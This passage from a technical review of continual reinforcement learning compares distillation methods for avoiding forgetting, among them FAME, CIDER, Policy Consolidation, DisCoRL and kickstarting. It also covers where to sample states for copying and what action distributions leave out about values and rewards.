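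Near the end of training on each task, FAME saves some of the states the agent visits and the actions it takes, about 1% to 2% of the task's data. The meta learner then trains on the saved pairs from all tasks by raising the probability of the saved actions. No teacher probabilities are necessary, because forward KL splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln p(a) - \sum_a p(a)\ln q(a)$$

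The first part depends only on the teacher $p$, so the student $q$ can reduce the divergence only through the second part. This is the average log-probability the student gives to the teacher's actions, and saved actions are enough to estimate it. If a teacher pulls the drawer 70% of the time, about 70 of 100 saved actions will be pulls, and the best-fitting student will also pull about 70% of the time. The estimate is noisier because each sample contains a single action, whereas Reset and Distill stores the full distribution.

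A second version of FAME replaces KL with the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If both policies choose a single movement from a normal distribution, it equals $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$. A difference of 1 cm between the means therefore adds 1 to the loss whatever the standard deviations, whereas KL penalises it more where the old policy had a smaller standard deviation.

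Sun and colleagues tested both versions on three sequences of ten simulated robot tasks. The final meta learner had a success rate of 73% with KL and 77% with the Wasserstein distance, a difference about as large as its standard error. Fine-tuning ended at 4%, and PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, ended at 49%. None of the alternatives tested on these tasks used distillation, so the experiment doesn't show whether FAME improves on Reset and Distill.

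The choice of starting point made little difference on the robot tasks. Forward transfer, measured here by learning speed relative to a random start, was 0.02 for the KL version, 0.00 for the Wasserstein version, and −0.27 for fine-tuning. The choice mattered more in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, where each sequence of seven tasks drew on only three games. When a game came back, the agent chose the meta learner 95% of the time, and forward transfer was 0.16. Fine-tuning also worked well on sequences of different modes of one full Atari game, scoring 0.65 on Space Invaders compared with 0.63 for FAME.

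These results help explain the disagreement between Progress and Compress and Reset and Distill. Starting from an old network works well when tasks recur or closely resemble each other, but can work very badly otherwise. A short trial at the beginning can help avoid the worst cases with little computation, although early rewards may not always predict which network will learn best.

The lasting networks in these methods also have a fixed size, so they may eventually run out of capacity. In one design that lets the student grow instead, separately trained teachers pass their skills to a student made up of many small expert networks, and the algorithm adds more experts once the existing ones are all in use. Such a student still needs stored examples of the old skills to prevent forgetting, because training on new skills can change the shared parts of the network and how it assigns inputs to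 experts.

### Learning under a frozen copy of the same network

CIDER, the method with which Li and colleagues taught a real robot six tasks without forgetting, has no separate learner. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the current actor becomes the teacher, and the actor itself continues training as the student. For task $k$, the distillation loss covers archived states from every earlier task:

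$$L_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B_i}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\big)\right]$$

where $B_i$ is the archive for task $i$. Each earlier task counts equally, however many states its archive contains. When Li and colleagues sampled from all the archives in proportion to their size, average success fell from 100% to 78%, because tasks with small archives got too little practice.

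They also varied how often the actor practised its old skills, using the two tasks that took longest to learn:

| Reinforcement learning updates per distillation update | Average success | Time to learn the current task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 34.9 minutes |
| 1 | 100% | 19.9 minutes |
| 2 | 97% | 19.9 minutes |

A ratio of 1:1 was clearly the best of the three tested for balancing stability and plasticity. Doubling the amount of distillation made learning 75% slower without measurably improving retention, while halving it caused slight forgetting and saved no time. The best ratio could be different for longer sequences, where each distillation update has to cover more old skills.

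The type of loss mattered much more than the direction of KL. With forward KL, reverse KL or the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's actions as the distillation loss, the robot still succeeded every time on its first task, inserting a plug into a socket, after learning its second. With a squared error on the actions, success on the first task fell to 17%. Li and colleagues suggest that squared error ignores the spread of the teacher's actions. This would matter for a task like inserting a plug, where a small error at the wrong moment can cause failure. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the good results of the Wasserstein version of FAME, which doesn't give precise movements extra weight either, but the simulated tasks may have required less precision.

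The comparison with replay is more relevant to value drift. One alternative to CIDER kept all old transitions and used them to train both actor and critic, but its average success after six tasks was 26%. CIDER used archived states from the same kind of data and reached 100%. With replay, the actor's behaviour in a drawer state depends on which action has the highest current critic estimate, so errors in those estimates for old tasks can change an old skill. Distillation instead trains the actor to reproduce the old action. This difference is a plausible reason for the gap, but Li and colleagues did not measure the critic's errors on old tasks.

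Other methods did no better. Fine-tuning and EWC both ended at 16.7%, the score of a policy that can do only one of the six tasks. The EWC result may be weak evidence about the method, because the researchers divided the penalty by the number of trainable weights, which could have made it too weak to matter. DisCoRL, which trains a separate expert for each task and merges them in one pass at the end, reached 51%.

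By the sixth task, CIDER's target for the first task comes from an actor that has already gone through several rounds of copying, so small errors could add up. If each round lowered the probability of pulling the drawer by 0.02, five rounds would lower it by 0.10, and the latest teacher would supply the lower figure as the target. Reset and Distill avoids this by storing the original expert's probabilities. In CIDER's main experiment such errors did no visible harm, and success in two other task orders was 96% and 98%, but six tasks may be too few for the problem to show.

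#### Why did continuing from the old network work here?

Li and colleagues found no sign of the negative transfer that made Ahn and colleagues reset their learner. Starting from the previous actor never took more training steps than starting afresh, and on a few tasks it took fewer. When they started the student from random weights on the fourth task, it learned that task perfectly but recovered the three earlier ones less well, with success rates of 94%, 98% and 79%, compared with 100% for the student that continued from the old actor.

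This doesn't test Reset and Distill, because the random student had to learn a new task and relearn three old ones at the same time, whereas Reset and Distill keeps the old skills in a different network. CIDER's robot also learned with the help of 15 human demonstrations per task, human corrections during training, and an image network pretrained on photographs. An agent that has to discover a solution by trial and error is more likely to get stuck with habits from the last task. A single network is probably enough when people show the robot what to do, but a separate learner probably becomes more useful when they don't.

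CIDER's actor and critic both read camera images through a small set of shared layers. Li and colleagues let distillation change these layers but stopped the actor's learning on the new task from changing them. When both could change the layers, training on the fourth task did not converge, which the researchers attribute to instability in the shared features. When neither could, the robot retained fewer than four tasks and needed more than 25 minutes to learn the current one. Because these layers are shared, a distillation loss that copies only actions can still affect the critic.

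### A chain of slower copies

All the methods so far take a special step when the task changes, such as freezing a teacher or resetting a learner. They can't do this if the task changes gradually, for example if the drawer gets stiffer over several months. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) presents a method that consolidates skills continuously. It has one visible policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and seven hidden policies arranged in a chain behind it.

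The idea comes from a model of memory in synapses, which its inventors describe as a row of beakers joined by tubes. Liquid poured into the first beaker slowly reaches the deeper ones, and they slowly push the first one's level back towards where it used to be. Kaplanis and colleagues replaced the levels with policies and the differences in level with KL divergences. With the settings for their experiments on alternating tasks, the visible policy $\pi_1$ has the loss

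$$L_1 = L_{\text{new}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_1^{\text{old}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2^{\text{old}})$$

and each hidden policy $\pi_k$ has the loss

$$L_k = 0.5 \times 4^{k-1}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_k^{\text{old}}) + 4\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{old}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{k+1}^{\text{old}})$$

where "old" means the version from the start of the current round of updates. (The last policy has no deeper neighbour.) The first term in $L_k$ slows the policy down. Its weight is 2 for the second policy in the chain and 8,192 for the eighth, so the deepest policy changes extremely slowly. The other two terms pull the policy towards its neighbours, four times as strongly towards the faster one.

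In the main experiment, an agent controlling a simulated body alternated between two similar tasks every million steps, for 20 million steps. In one pair of tasks, the body was a humanoid whose leg size differed between the tasks. None of the standard PPO variants learned both humanoid tasks, while the agent with the chain continued to improve on both. Cutting the chain from eight policies to four or two, with the deepest policy as slow as before, did some harm, but shortening the agent's memory by making the deepest policy faster did much more. The method also performed poorly when the tasks alternated much more quickly, perhaps because one network without a task label could not easily represent both policies.

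These results are weaker evidence about forgetting than they first appear. Kaplanis and colleagues recorded rewards only on the task in training, so a skill that vanished and quickly returned could look much like one that had survived. They compared the chain only with versions of PPO, not with EWC, replay or other distillation methods. They ran each setting three times.

They also tested the hidden policies directly. Surprisingly, the deep, slow policies did not preserve old humanoid skills as backups the agent could simply switch to. Every policy in the chain quickly got worse at one task when training on the other began, and the visible policy was almost always the best of the eight.

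Kaplanis and colleagues think this happens because the loss compares single actions rather than whole sequences of behaviour. Another likely cause is that the chain keeps no old states. It compares policies only in the states the visible policy is currently visiting, so during the block task, nothing directly checks what a hidden policy would do at the drawer.

### What each method keeps

The methods differ in what they must store, in whether they need to know that the task has changed, and in what happens to the critic:

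| Method | Kept from earlier tasks | Needs task boundaries | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and Compress | A second network and one set of weight importances | Yes | Not distilled |
| Reset and Distill | An offline actor and a small sample of states and action probabilities per task | Yes | Reset after each task |
| FAME | A meta learner and 1–2% of each task's states and actions | Yes | Not part of the meta learner |
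| CIDER | An archive of states per task, with the teacher's outputs | Yes | Trained on the current task only |
| Policy Consolidation | Seven hidden networks | No | Not consolidated |

Progress and Compress needs the least memory for a long sequence, because its size does not grow with the number of tasks. On the 50 alphabets it needed 0.66 million parameters, compared with 11.1 million for ordinary EWC and 108 million for a method that adds a network for every task. Policy Consolidation also has a fixed size. CIDER's archives grow with the number of tasks, though the computation per update does not. For a robot with a few dozen skills this growth is probably acceptable, since the methods that store states have much better evidence of retention than Progress and Compress and Policy Consolidation, which do not.

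Most of the methods require knowing when the task has changed, but not which task it is. Schwarz and colleagues point out that this requirement is much easier to meet, since a shift in simple statistics such as the average reward may be enough to detect a change. The distinction is not always clear in practice. CIDER's actor receives no task label, but an operator selects the right camera settings for each task, and the scenes look different enough for the actor to tell them apart.

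None of the five methods distils the critic's old estimates into its lasting memory. Reset and Distill discards them because, in its experiments, old weights made new tasks harder to learn. CIDER carries its critics from task to task without protecting them. Policy Consolidation penalises only changes in action probabilities, though Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that the chain could concentrate on states where the estimated values of the available actions differ widely, since the choice of action matters most there. By contrast, CLEAR copies old value estimates along with the policy, and CRL-VLA, a method for robots that follow written instructions, keeps a frozen critic.

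An agent can perform its old skills without a critic, but not having one becomes a problem when the agent has to resume learning from an old skill. In the version of FAME for Q-networks, the fast learner estimates Q-values, but the meta learner stores only action probabilities, which don't determine the values. A policy that pulls the drawer with probability 0.88 could come from Q-values of 10.00 and 9.98 or of 1.00 and 0.98. Sun and colleagues therefore can't copy the meta learner's weights into the fast learner. Instead, they add a temporary KL penalty that keeps the fast learner's choices close to the old policy early in training, while it relearns the values from new experience.

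Their experiments also include two attempts to preserve values, and both did badly. On MinAtar, PT-DQN, which stores its lasting knowledge as a permanent value function, ended with average scores of 0.39 in one game and zero in the other two, compared with 14.5, 18.7 and 1.7 for FAME. On the robot tasks, a baseline that averaged the critic's learning targets over all past tasks succeeded only 1% of the time. Neither is a fair test of copying values as well as actions, because PT-DQN has no separate copy of the policy to fall back on, and an average over tasks with different rewards may not be the correct value for any of them.

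## On which states should the old policy be copied?

A distillation loss constrains the student only on the states where the algorithm computes it. Suppose every stored drawer state shows the gripper squarely on the handle. The student can match the teacher on all of them and still behave badly once the gripper has slipped to one side, a state the teacher never reached. (For language models, where the state is the text written so far, the same problem arises.)

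*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how such errors compound when an agent learns by copying an expert. After one mistake, the agent may reach states absent from the expert's demonstrations, which makes further mistakes more likely. If the agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and always recovers at once, an attempt of 50 steps contains 0.5 bad steps on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the average is about 11, and for an attempt of 100 steps it is about 37. The remedy is to train the agent on the states it reaches itself, so that mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the attempt.

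An agent that has moved on to a new task no longer reaches old-task states, so it can't easily copy the old policy on them. In practice, the states used for copying come from one of four sources: states saved during the old task, states the student visits now, inputs from the new task, or states gathered by another policy.

### The teacher's states, the student's, or a random walker's

DisCoRL, which trains a separate expert for each task and merges them afterwards, relies on saved states. Traoré, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2019), in *DisCoRL*, taught a small wheeled robot, seen from above, to drive to a red target, circle a blue tag and escape from another robot. After training each expert, the method builds a dataset in three steps:

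1. The expert starts from a random position and acts until the attempt ends.
2. At each step, the algorithm saves the camera image and the expert's action probabilities, for a total of about 10,000 samples per task.
3. The algorithm deletes the expert, and the old environment is no longer available.

A new student then trains on the saved data from all tasks. For the first task, the researchers ended each recording after ten contacts with the target, so that most images would show the robot approaching it.

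They also tried sending a "grid walker" through the whole arena, with the expert supplying its action probabilities for every image but not controlling the robot. The walker covered far more positions, but students trained on its data were unstable or performed poorly. On circling and escaping, these students did no better than those trained on the movements of an untrained policy. Students trained on the expert's own attempts came close to the expert on every task.

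Traoré and colleagues point out that circling and escaping require the robot to keep moving or to anticipate another robot. A likely explanation is that a grid walk contains few of the situations that matter. For example, the pursuing robot follows the learner, so its position depends on where the learner has just been. A grid walk produces combinations of positions that would rarely occur in a real escape. The choice of loss seems to have mattered less. Students trained with four different losses averaged between 0.68 and 0.77 of normal performance, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.22.

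DisCoRL's experts did not have to share control with the student. Czarnecki and colleagues compared three ways of choosing states for distillation in 1,000 random grid worlds: letting the teacher choose the moves, letting the student choose them, and drawing states uniformly. The student reached the teacher's performance in about a third as many steps when it chose the moves as when the teacher did, and in about a tenth as many as with uniform sampling. A nearly deterministic teacher visits only a small part of the world, so a student that trains on the teacher's path doesn't learn how to get back to it. The advantage of letting the student choose disappeared as the teacher's actions became more random.

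Both experiments found that covering every state equally is wasteful. Their results on using the teacher's states don't conflict, because DisCoRL's random starting positions already added some variety and DisCoRL did not test student-driven sampling. The grid-world results probably apply best to an agent's newest skill. While the drawer is still there, the student can try to open it and the teacher can supply the right action in each state. Once only the block remains, the student can no longer practice on the drawer.

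Student-driven sampling also has a mathematical flaw. The student's policy determines how often each state appears in the loss, but the usual update leaves out this dependence and is therefore not the gradient of any loss. Simple students still converge to the teacher when there are no rewards, but Czarnecki and colleagues constructed an example with rewards in which the student can't distinguish two states that the teacher can, and its policy oscillates forever. Their correction adds a penalty to the reward whenever the student moves to a state where it disagrees with the teacher. They suspect that researchers rarely notice the problem because lowering the learning rate or stopping training early hides it.

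If the teacher's value function is available, it can guide the student in states where the teacher's actions are poor. One option is to add $V_{\text{old}}(s') - V_{\text{old}}(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, these terms cancel over a whole episode except at the two ends, so they don't change which policy is best. In a simple corridor task with a bad teacher, this bonus slowed learning, but the student still learned the task, whereas students that copied the teacher's actions failed. The student can also bootstrap from the teacher's value estimates. This can improve on the teacher, but progress levels off early if the teacher is weak.

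### Using only the new task's inputs

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) presents a method for training image classifiers on a new task when the old data wasn't kept. Before training on the new task, the method runs the old network on every new image and records its probabilities for the old categories. For example, a network trained to classify animals still outputs some probability for each animal when shown a kitchen. These probabilities are useless as labels, but training the network to reproduce them while it learns types of room limits how much its shared layers can change. The new categories get their own output layer, so the two objectives don't compete for the same outputs.

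Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new images may represent the old task poorly, but their networks still kept most of their accuracy on it. The A-LTM paper, which describes a nearly identical method, instead concluded that the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem say the conclusions differ mainly because they started with a network trained on a large dataset and added smaller tasks, whereas the A-LTM experiments went from small datasets to large ones. If they are right, the method works best when the new task requires relatively little change to the network.

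Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, split a collection of photographs at random into four parts and trained a network on each in turn. Learning without Forgetting did about as well as replay with 15% of the earlier images, but worse than replay with 30%. The random split favours Learning without Forgetting, because the new photographs are the same kind of images as the old ones. Hess and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the network's features before measuring accuracy, so the result concerns the features and not the old outputs.

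In reinforcement learning, the new task's inputs are the states the student visits while learning it. For the robot, these would be views of a block with no drawer handle in sight, so the loss doesn't measure how the student would act on a handle. An actor without a task label also has only one set of outputs, so matching the teacher on block states means doing with the block whatever the drawer policy would have done, which is probably useless.

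### When a skill is needed only late in a task

Copying on the student's current states can work very well if the teacher is already good at the current task. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to speed up training. The student acts, the teacher supplies its action probabilities for the same states, and the weight of the copying loss changes during training so that the student can eventually surpass the teacher. On 30 simulated 3D tasks, a large student needed about 1 billion frames to match its smaller teacher's performance after 10 billion, and it finished 43% above the teacher. By 2 billion frames, the weight of the copying loss was almost zero. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) used kickstarting on a larger scale, with a 23-million-parameter teacher guiding a 265-million-parameter student for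 the first four billion steps.

Kickstarting was not designed to prevent forgetting, but *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) compares it for this purpose with behavioural cloning on saved states, in agents that continue training from a pre-trained policy. Such agents can forget even if the task never changes, because they see different parts of the task at different times.

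"Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem" divides the states of a task into CLOSE states, which the agent reaches from the start, and FAR states, which it reaches only after getting through the CLOSE ones. If a robot can already pick up an object but must first open a drawer to reach it, the drawer states are CLOSE and the object states are FAR. While the robot is learning to open the drawer, it doesn't practise picking up the object, and the updates can destroy that skill before the robot can use it.

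A model with only two weights, $w$ and $b$, shows how this happens. An agent must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It moves right with probability $\sigma(wo + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the observation $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way home. Suppose the agent has been trained only on the way home and relies almost entirely on $b = -3$, so it moves right with probability 0.05. To learn the way out, it might raise $b$ to 3. It then moves right with probability 0.95 on the way home too, so it can't bring the apple back. Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when the apple was further away and when $c$ was small, which encourages the agent to rely on $b$.

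This commonly happens in two ways. In a state coverage gap, the pre-trained agent has learned only the FAR part, like the robot that can pick up objects but not open drawers. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that could do the whole task. Its errors keep it from reaching the FAR states often enough to maintain its skills there.

Both remedies use the same forward KL. Cloning averages it over stored states from pre-training ($s\sim B$), while kickstarting averages it over the states the student currently visits ($s\sim \pi_\theta$).

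#### NetHack: kickstarting wins

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game. The pre-trained agent was a network that had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a strong rule-based program, and scored 5,218 but rarely left the first level. These are the average scores over 1,000 games after further training:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| From random weights | 776 |
| Fine-tuning | 647 |
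| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning erased nearly all of the agent's skill, while kickstarting doubled its score. The teacher was reasonably good in the states the student visited, so copying it there helped.

Cloning and kickstarting differed in the weight of their losses as well as in the choice of states. The cloning weight stayed at 2.0 throughout, while the kickstarting weight started at 0.5 and halved about every 35,000 training steps. The kickstarted agent therefore had much more freedom to improve on its teacher, which could account for part of the gap.

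Cloning was better than kickstarting at preserving one skill from deeper in the dungeon, solving a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this by placing agents directly at the puzzle. The cloned agent kept rehearsing Sokoban because the saved states, taken from AutoAscend's games, included it. The kickstarted agent met no such states early in training and struggled to keep the skill. In complete games, neither agent solved more than a tiny part of the puzzle on average, so this advantage did not improve the cloned agent's score.

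#### Montezuma's Revenge and the robot: cloning wins

In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had learned to play from Room 7 onwards and then had to start from Room 1. In the robot task, it had learned only the last two of four stages and then had to complete all four in a single attempt: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, removing a bolt and pushing an object around a wall.

Behavioural cloning worked best in both. On the robot task, it completed all four stages 80% of the time, while plain fine-tuning performed about the same as training from random weights. Kickstarting failed so completely that the researchers left its results out of the figures. It made the student copy the teacher in the early rooms and stages, where the teacher had never learned what to do, while the student wasn't visiting the later ones, where the teacher's actions would have helped.

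Even partial forgetting was harmful. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the robot still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions for the final stage, but its success rate there had already fallen to zero. A skill that depends on many correct actions in a row can fail when the robot forgets only some of them.

To test the explanation, Wołczyk and colleagues moved the familiar stages to the beginning of the task. Plain fine-tuning then worked as well as the methods that protect old skills, and sometimes slightly better. They also varied how many unfamiliar stages came first. Forward transfer, measured by learning speed, fell quickly for plain fine-tuning but hardly changed for cloning. These are the results for the stage of pushing an object around a wall:

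| Unfamiliar stages first | Fine-tuning | EWC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Together, these experiments make a good case that forgetting happens because the agent isn't visiting the states where it needs the skill. A robot that has moved from drawers to blocks is in a similar position to the agent in Montezuma's Revenge. Its teacher is competent only in states the robot isn't visiting, so it should probably copy the teacher on saved states.

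Saved states also have a drawback, since the old policy may have performed poorly in some of them and it can be hard to tell which are worth protecting. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of cloning and kickstarting but did not test a combination.

### Keeping all the data can still fail

Zhou, Bohez and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting and Imbalance in Robot Lifelong Learning with Off-policy Data*, found that saving every transition and continuing to train on all of them doesn't prevent forgetting. They spent 200,000 steps training a simulated two-legged robot to walk, then changed its body or the ground and trained it for another million. In one case, they bent its right hip joints by 0.3 radians. The robot's performance with its original body dropped sharply after the change, even though the replay buffer kept everything.

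The critic is probably the cause. For the original body, it sometimes overestimates the value of actions that are not in the data, and bootstrapping spreads these errors to other states. Normally, the robot would try such an action, get less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but it can't do this for a body it no longer has. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the stored actions avoid the problem but learn the new situation more slowly.

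Zhou and colleagues therefore separated data collection from training the final policy. An ordinary algorithm collects the data without regard to forgetting. At the end, a more cautious algorithm trains a new actor and critic on everything in the buffer. They call this offline distillation, although the new policy learns from the data alone, without a teacher network. The method doesn't require knowing when the robot's body changed.

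This raised another problem. When the researchers trained on the combined data with a less cautious setting, the robot sometimes walked much worse with its original body than if they had used only the original data. At the same time, the critic's estimates for the original data went up, so it was clearly overestimating. Two imbalances contributed:

- Quality: the robot could already walk when its body changed, so the later data had higher returns and pushed up the critic's estimates for the earlier data. Halving the rewards in the later data fixed the problem.
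- Size: there was five times as much later data, so the actor fitted the original data less well and chose more actions outside it. Giving each body its own actor also fixed the problem.

Both repairs require knowing which data belongs to which body, so the researchers used them only to find the cause. Their practical fix is to keep the new policy closer to the data. The policy learns to imitate the stored actions, giving each one the weight

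$$\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $A$ is the critic's estimate of the advantage and $\beta$ is a temperature. If two actions have estimated advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, the better one gets 2.7 times as much weight when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as much when $\beta = 0.1$. A higher temperature therefore limits the damage when the critic ranks the actions wrongly. With $\beta = 1$, the robot walked reasonably well with both bodies over a wide range of data ratios, although performance with the new body dropped slightly. Simply balancing the amounts of data was not enough.

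The evidence comes from a single simulated robot with three runs per setting, but the tests of the cause are unusually thorough. Plain imitation of the combined data worked reasonably well with the original body, which points to the critic rather than a general difficulty with unbalanced data. This explanation also fits the CIDER experiments, where replay through a critic gave poor retention.

### What to store before the old task disappears

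Each source of states requires something different to be available later:

| States for copying | What the agent needs later |
|---|---|
| Saved from the old task | The states, plus recorded action probabilities or a frozen teacher |
| Visited by the student now | A frozen teacher, and the old environment if the states are to come from the old task |
| Inputs of the new task | A frozen teacher, or its responses recorded before training |
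| Gathered by another policy | The old environment, or saved states with the teacher's action probabilities |

Offline distillation needs complete transitions, including rewards and next states, but doesn't need a teacher. Storing only states and action probabilities takes less space, but without rewards, a critic can't learn old values from them.

The space needed to store states depends mainly on what the robot observes. DisCoRL's images and probabilities for three tasks took up 554.6 MB, compared with 1.1 MB for the finished student. Deleting each expert saved only about 5 MB. In *Continual World*, where an observation is 12 numbers, 10,000 states need about 0.5 MB at ordinary precision. A small store may be enough. On the four-stage robot task, 100 saved samples preserved good performance, though performance on the old skills dropped further early in fine-tuning than with a larger store.

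If an agent has neither old data nor the old environment, Wołczyk and colleagues recommend EWC or kickstarting. Their results suggest that EWC is better when the new task starts in states the old policy never learned to handle.

It makes sense to record imperfect attempts as well as perfect ones while the old task is still available. Starting the drawer robot from random positions, or letting an imperfect student act while the teacher supplies the correct probabilities, would add states in which the gripper has missed the handle. Later training may cause mistakes nobody anticipated, and by then the robot can no longer collect the states needed to correct them.

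## What does an action distribution leave out?

The distillation losses described so far use only the teacher's action probabilities. How the teacher chooses its actions determines whether anyone could work out the old values from these probabilities.

### From probabilities back to values

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If it pulls a drawer instead of pushing it, pulling has the higher Q-value, but the gap could be 0.01 or 100. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this ambiguity as a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

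A softmax policy contains more information, because its probabilities depend on the size of the gap. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for entropy. If the bonus has weight $\lambda$, which acts as a temperature, the best policy is

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

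where Q and V also count future bonuses. Taking logarithms for two actions and subtracting gives the difference between their Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}$$

At a temperature of 1, Q-values of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the formula returns a gap of 1. But Q-values of 100 and 99 give the same probabilities, so the policy determines the gap between the Q-values but not their level. If the temperature is unknown, even the gap is uncertain, since Q-values of 10 and 0 at a temperature of 10 also give 0.73 and 0.27.

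The calculation also needs accurate probabilities. With Q-values of 10 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 tries. FAME stores sampled actions instead of probabilities. It would probably never record the worse action in such a state, so its data would look as if they came from a greedy policy.

More seriously, many actors are not a softmax over their Q-values. An actor trained without an entropy bonus may take a slightly better action almost every time, because training kept raising that action's probability. If the drawer robot pulls 99% of the time, pulling could be far better than the alternatives or only a little better.

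### Different rewards, same behaviour

The missing level has a counterpart in the reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that adding a certain kind of extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, called the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a whole attempt these terms cancel, apart from the $-\Phi(s)$ at the start. Every Q-value in state $s$ therefore changes by $-\Phi(s)$, as does $V(s)$, and the advantages stay the same.

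Suppose the potential is −10 in every state until the drawer opens and 0 afterwards, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The robot then receives an extra 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 at each step that leaves the drawer closed and an extra 10 when it opens. A state whose value was 0.86 now has a value of 10.86. A robot that never opens the drawer also gains 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, so the change gives the robot no reason to behave differently. Two critics could therefore differ by 10 in every state before the drawer opens and each be correct for its own reward function.

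Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies, although it changes the gaps between Q-values. Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward for moving between states that is not potential-based can make the old policy suboptimal in some environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two reward functions lead to the same softmax policy if and only if they differ only by a potential-based term and by changes that shift reward between possible next states without altering the expected reward.

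Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function has 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 are the state values, one per state. For any set of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the given policy. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) extend this result to continuous states in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, and use least squares to select one of the possible reward functions. They acknowledge that this selection doesn't remove the ambiguity.

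Observing the agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. A saved copy of one drawer policy doesn't allow this comparison. It would be simpler to save $V(s)$ with each stored state. For a softmax policy with a known temperature, $V(s)$ is enough to recover the Q-values of all actions in that state, since $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \lambda \ln \pi(a|s)$.

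Getting a good policy from values is easier than getting values from a policy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a student trained on the immediate reward plus the teacher's value for the next state gets a return at least as high as the teacher's. However, the proof assumes that the teacher's values are correct, and the student has to train on the task itself.

### Equal KL, unequal loss

If a teacher always takes the better of two actions and the student takes the worse one 10% of the time, the forward KL is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, whatever the Q-values are. The student loses 0.1 on average in a state where the Q-values are 1 and 0, and 1.0 in a state where they are 10 and 0. An unweighted penalty corrects the student equally strongly in both states.

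KL also doesn't measure whether a departure from the teacher helps or hurts. A softmax teacher with Q-values of 1 and 0 takes the better action 73% of the time. A student that takes it 90% of the time and one that takes it 50% of the time both have a forward KL of about 0.11, but the first student's expected value is 0.17 higher than the teacher's and the second's is 0.23 lower.

KL divergence preserves the teacher's ranking of actions but doesn't capture how much the ranking matters. Rusu and colleagues found the opposite weakness in squared error on Q-values.

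### The performance difference lemma

The loss in a single state doesn't determine the loss over a whole task, because a different action can also lead to different states. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the total. To compare a new policy with an old one, follow the new policy and add up the discounted advantages of its actions, as measured under the old policy. The sum equals the difference in expected return:

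$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{new}},\,a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\left[A^{\text{old}}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return from the start of the task, and $d_{\text{new}}$ is the state distribution under the new policy, with later steps discounted.

The proof uses the definition of an action's advantage, which is the expected value of $r + \gamma V^{\text{old}}(s') - V^{\text{old}}(s)$. When we add up these terms along an attempt by the new policy, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

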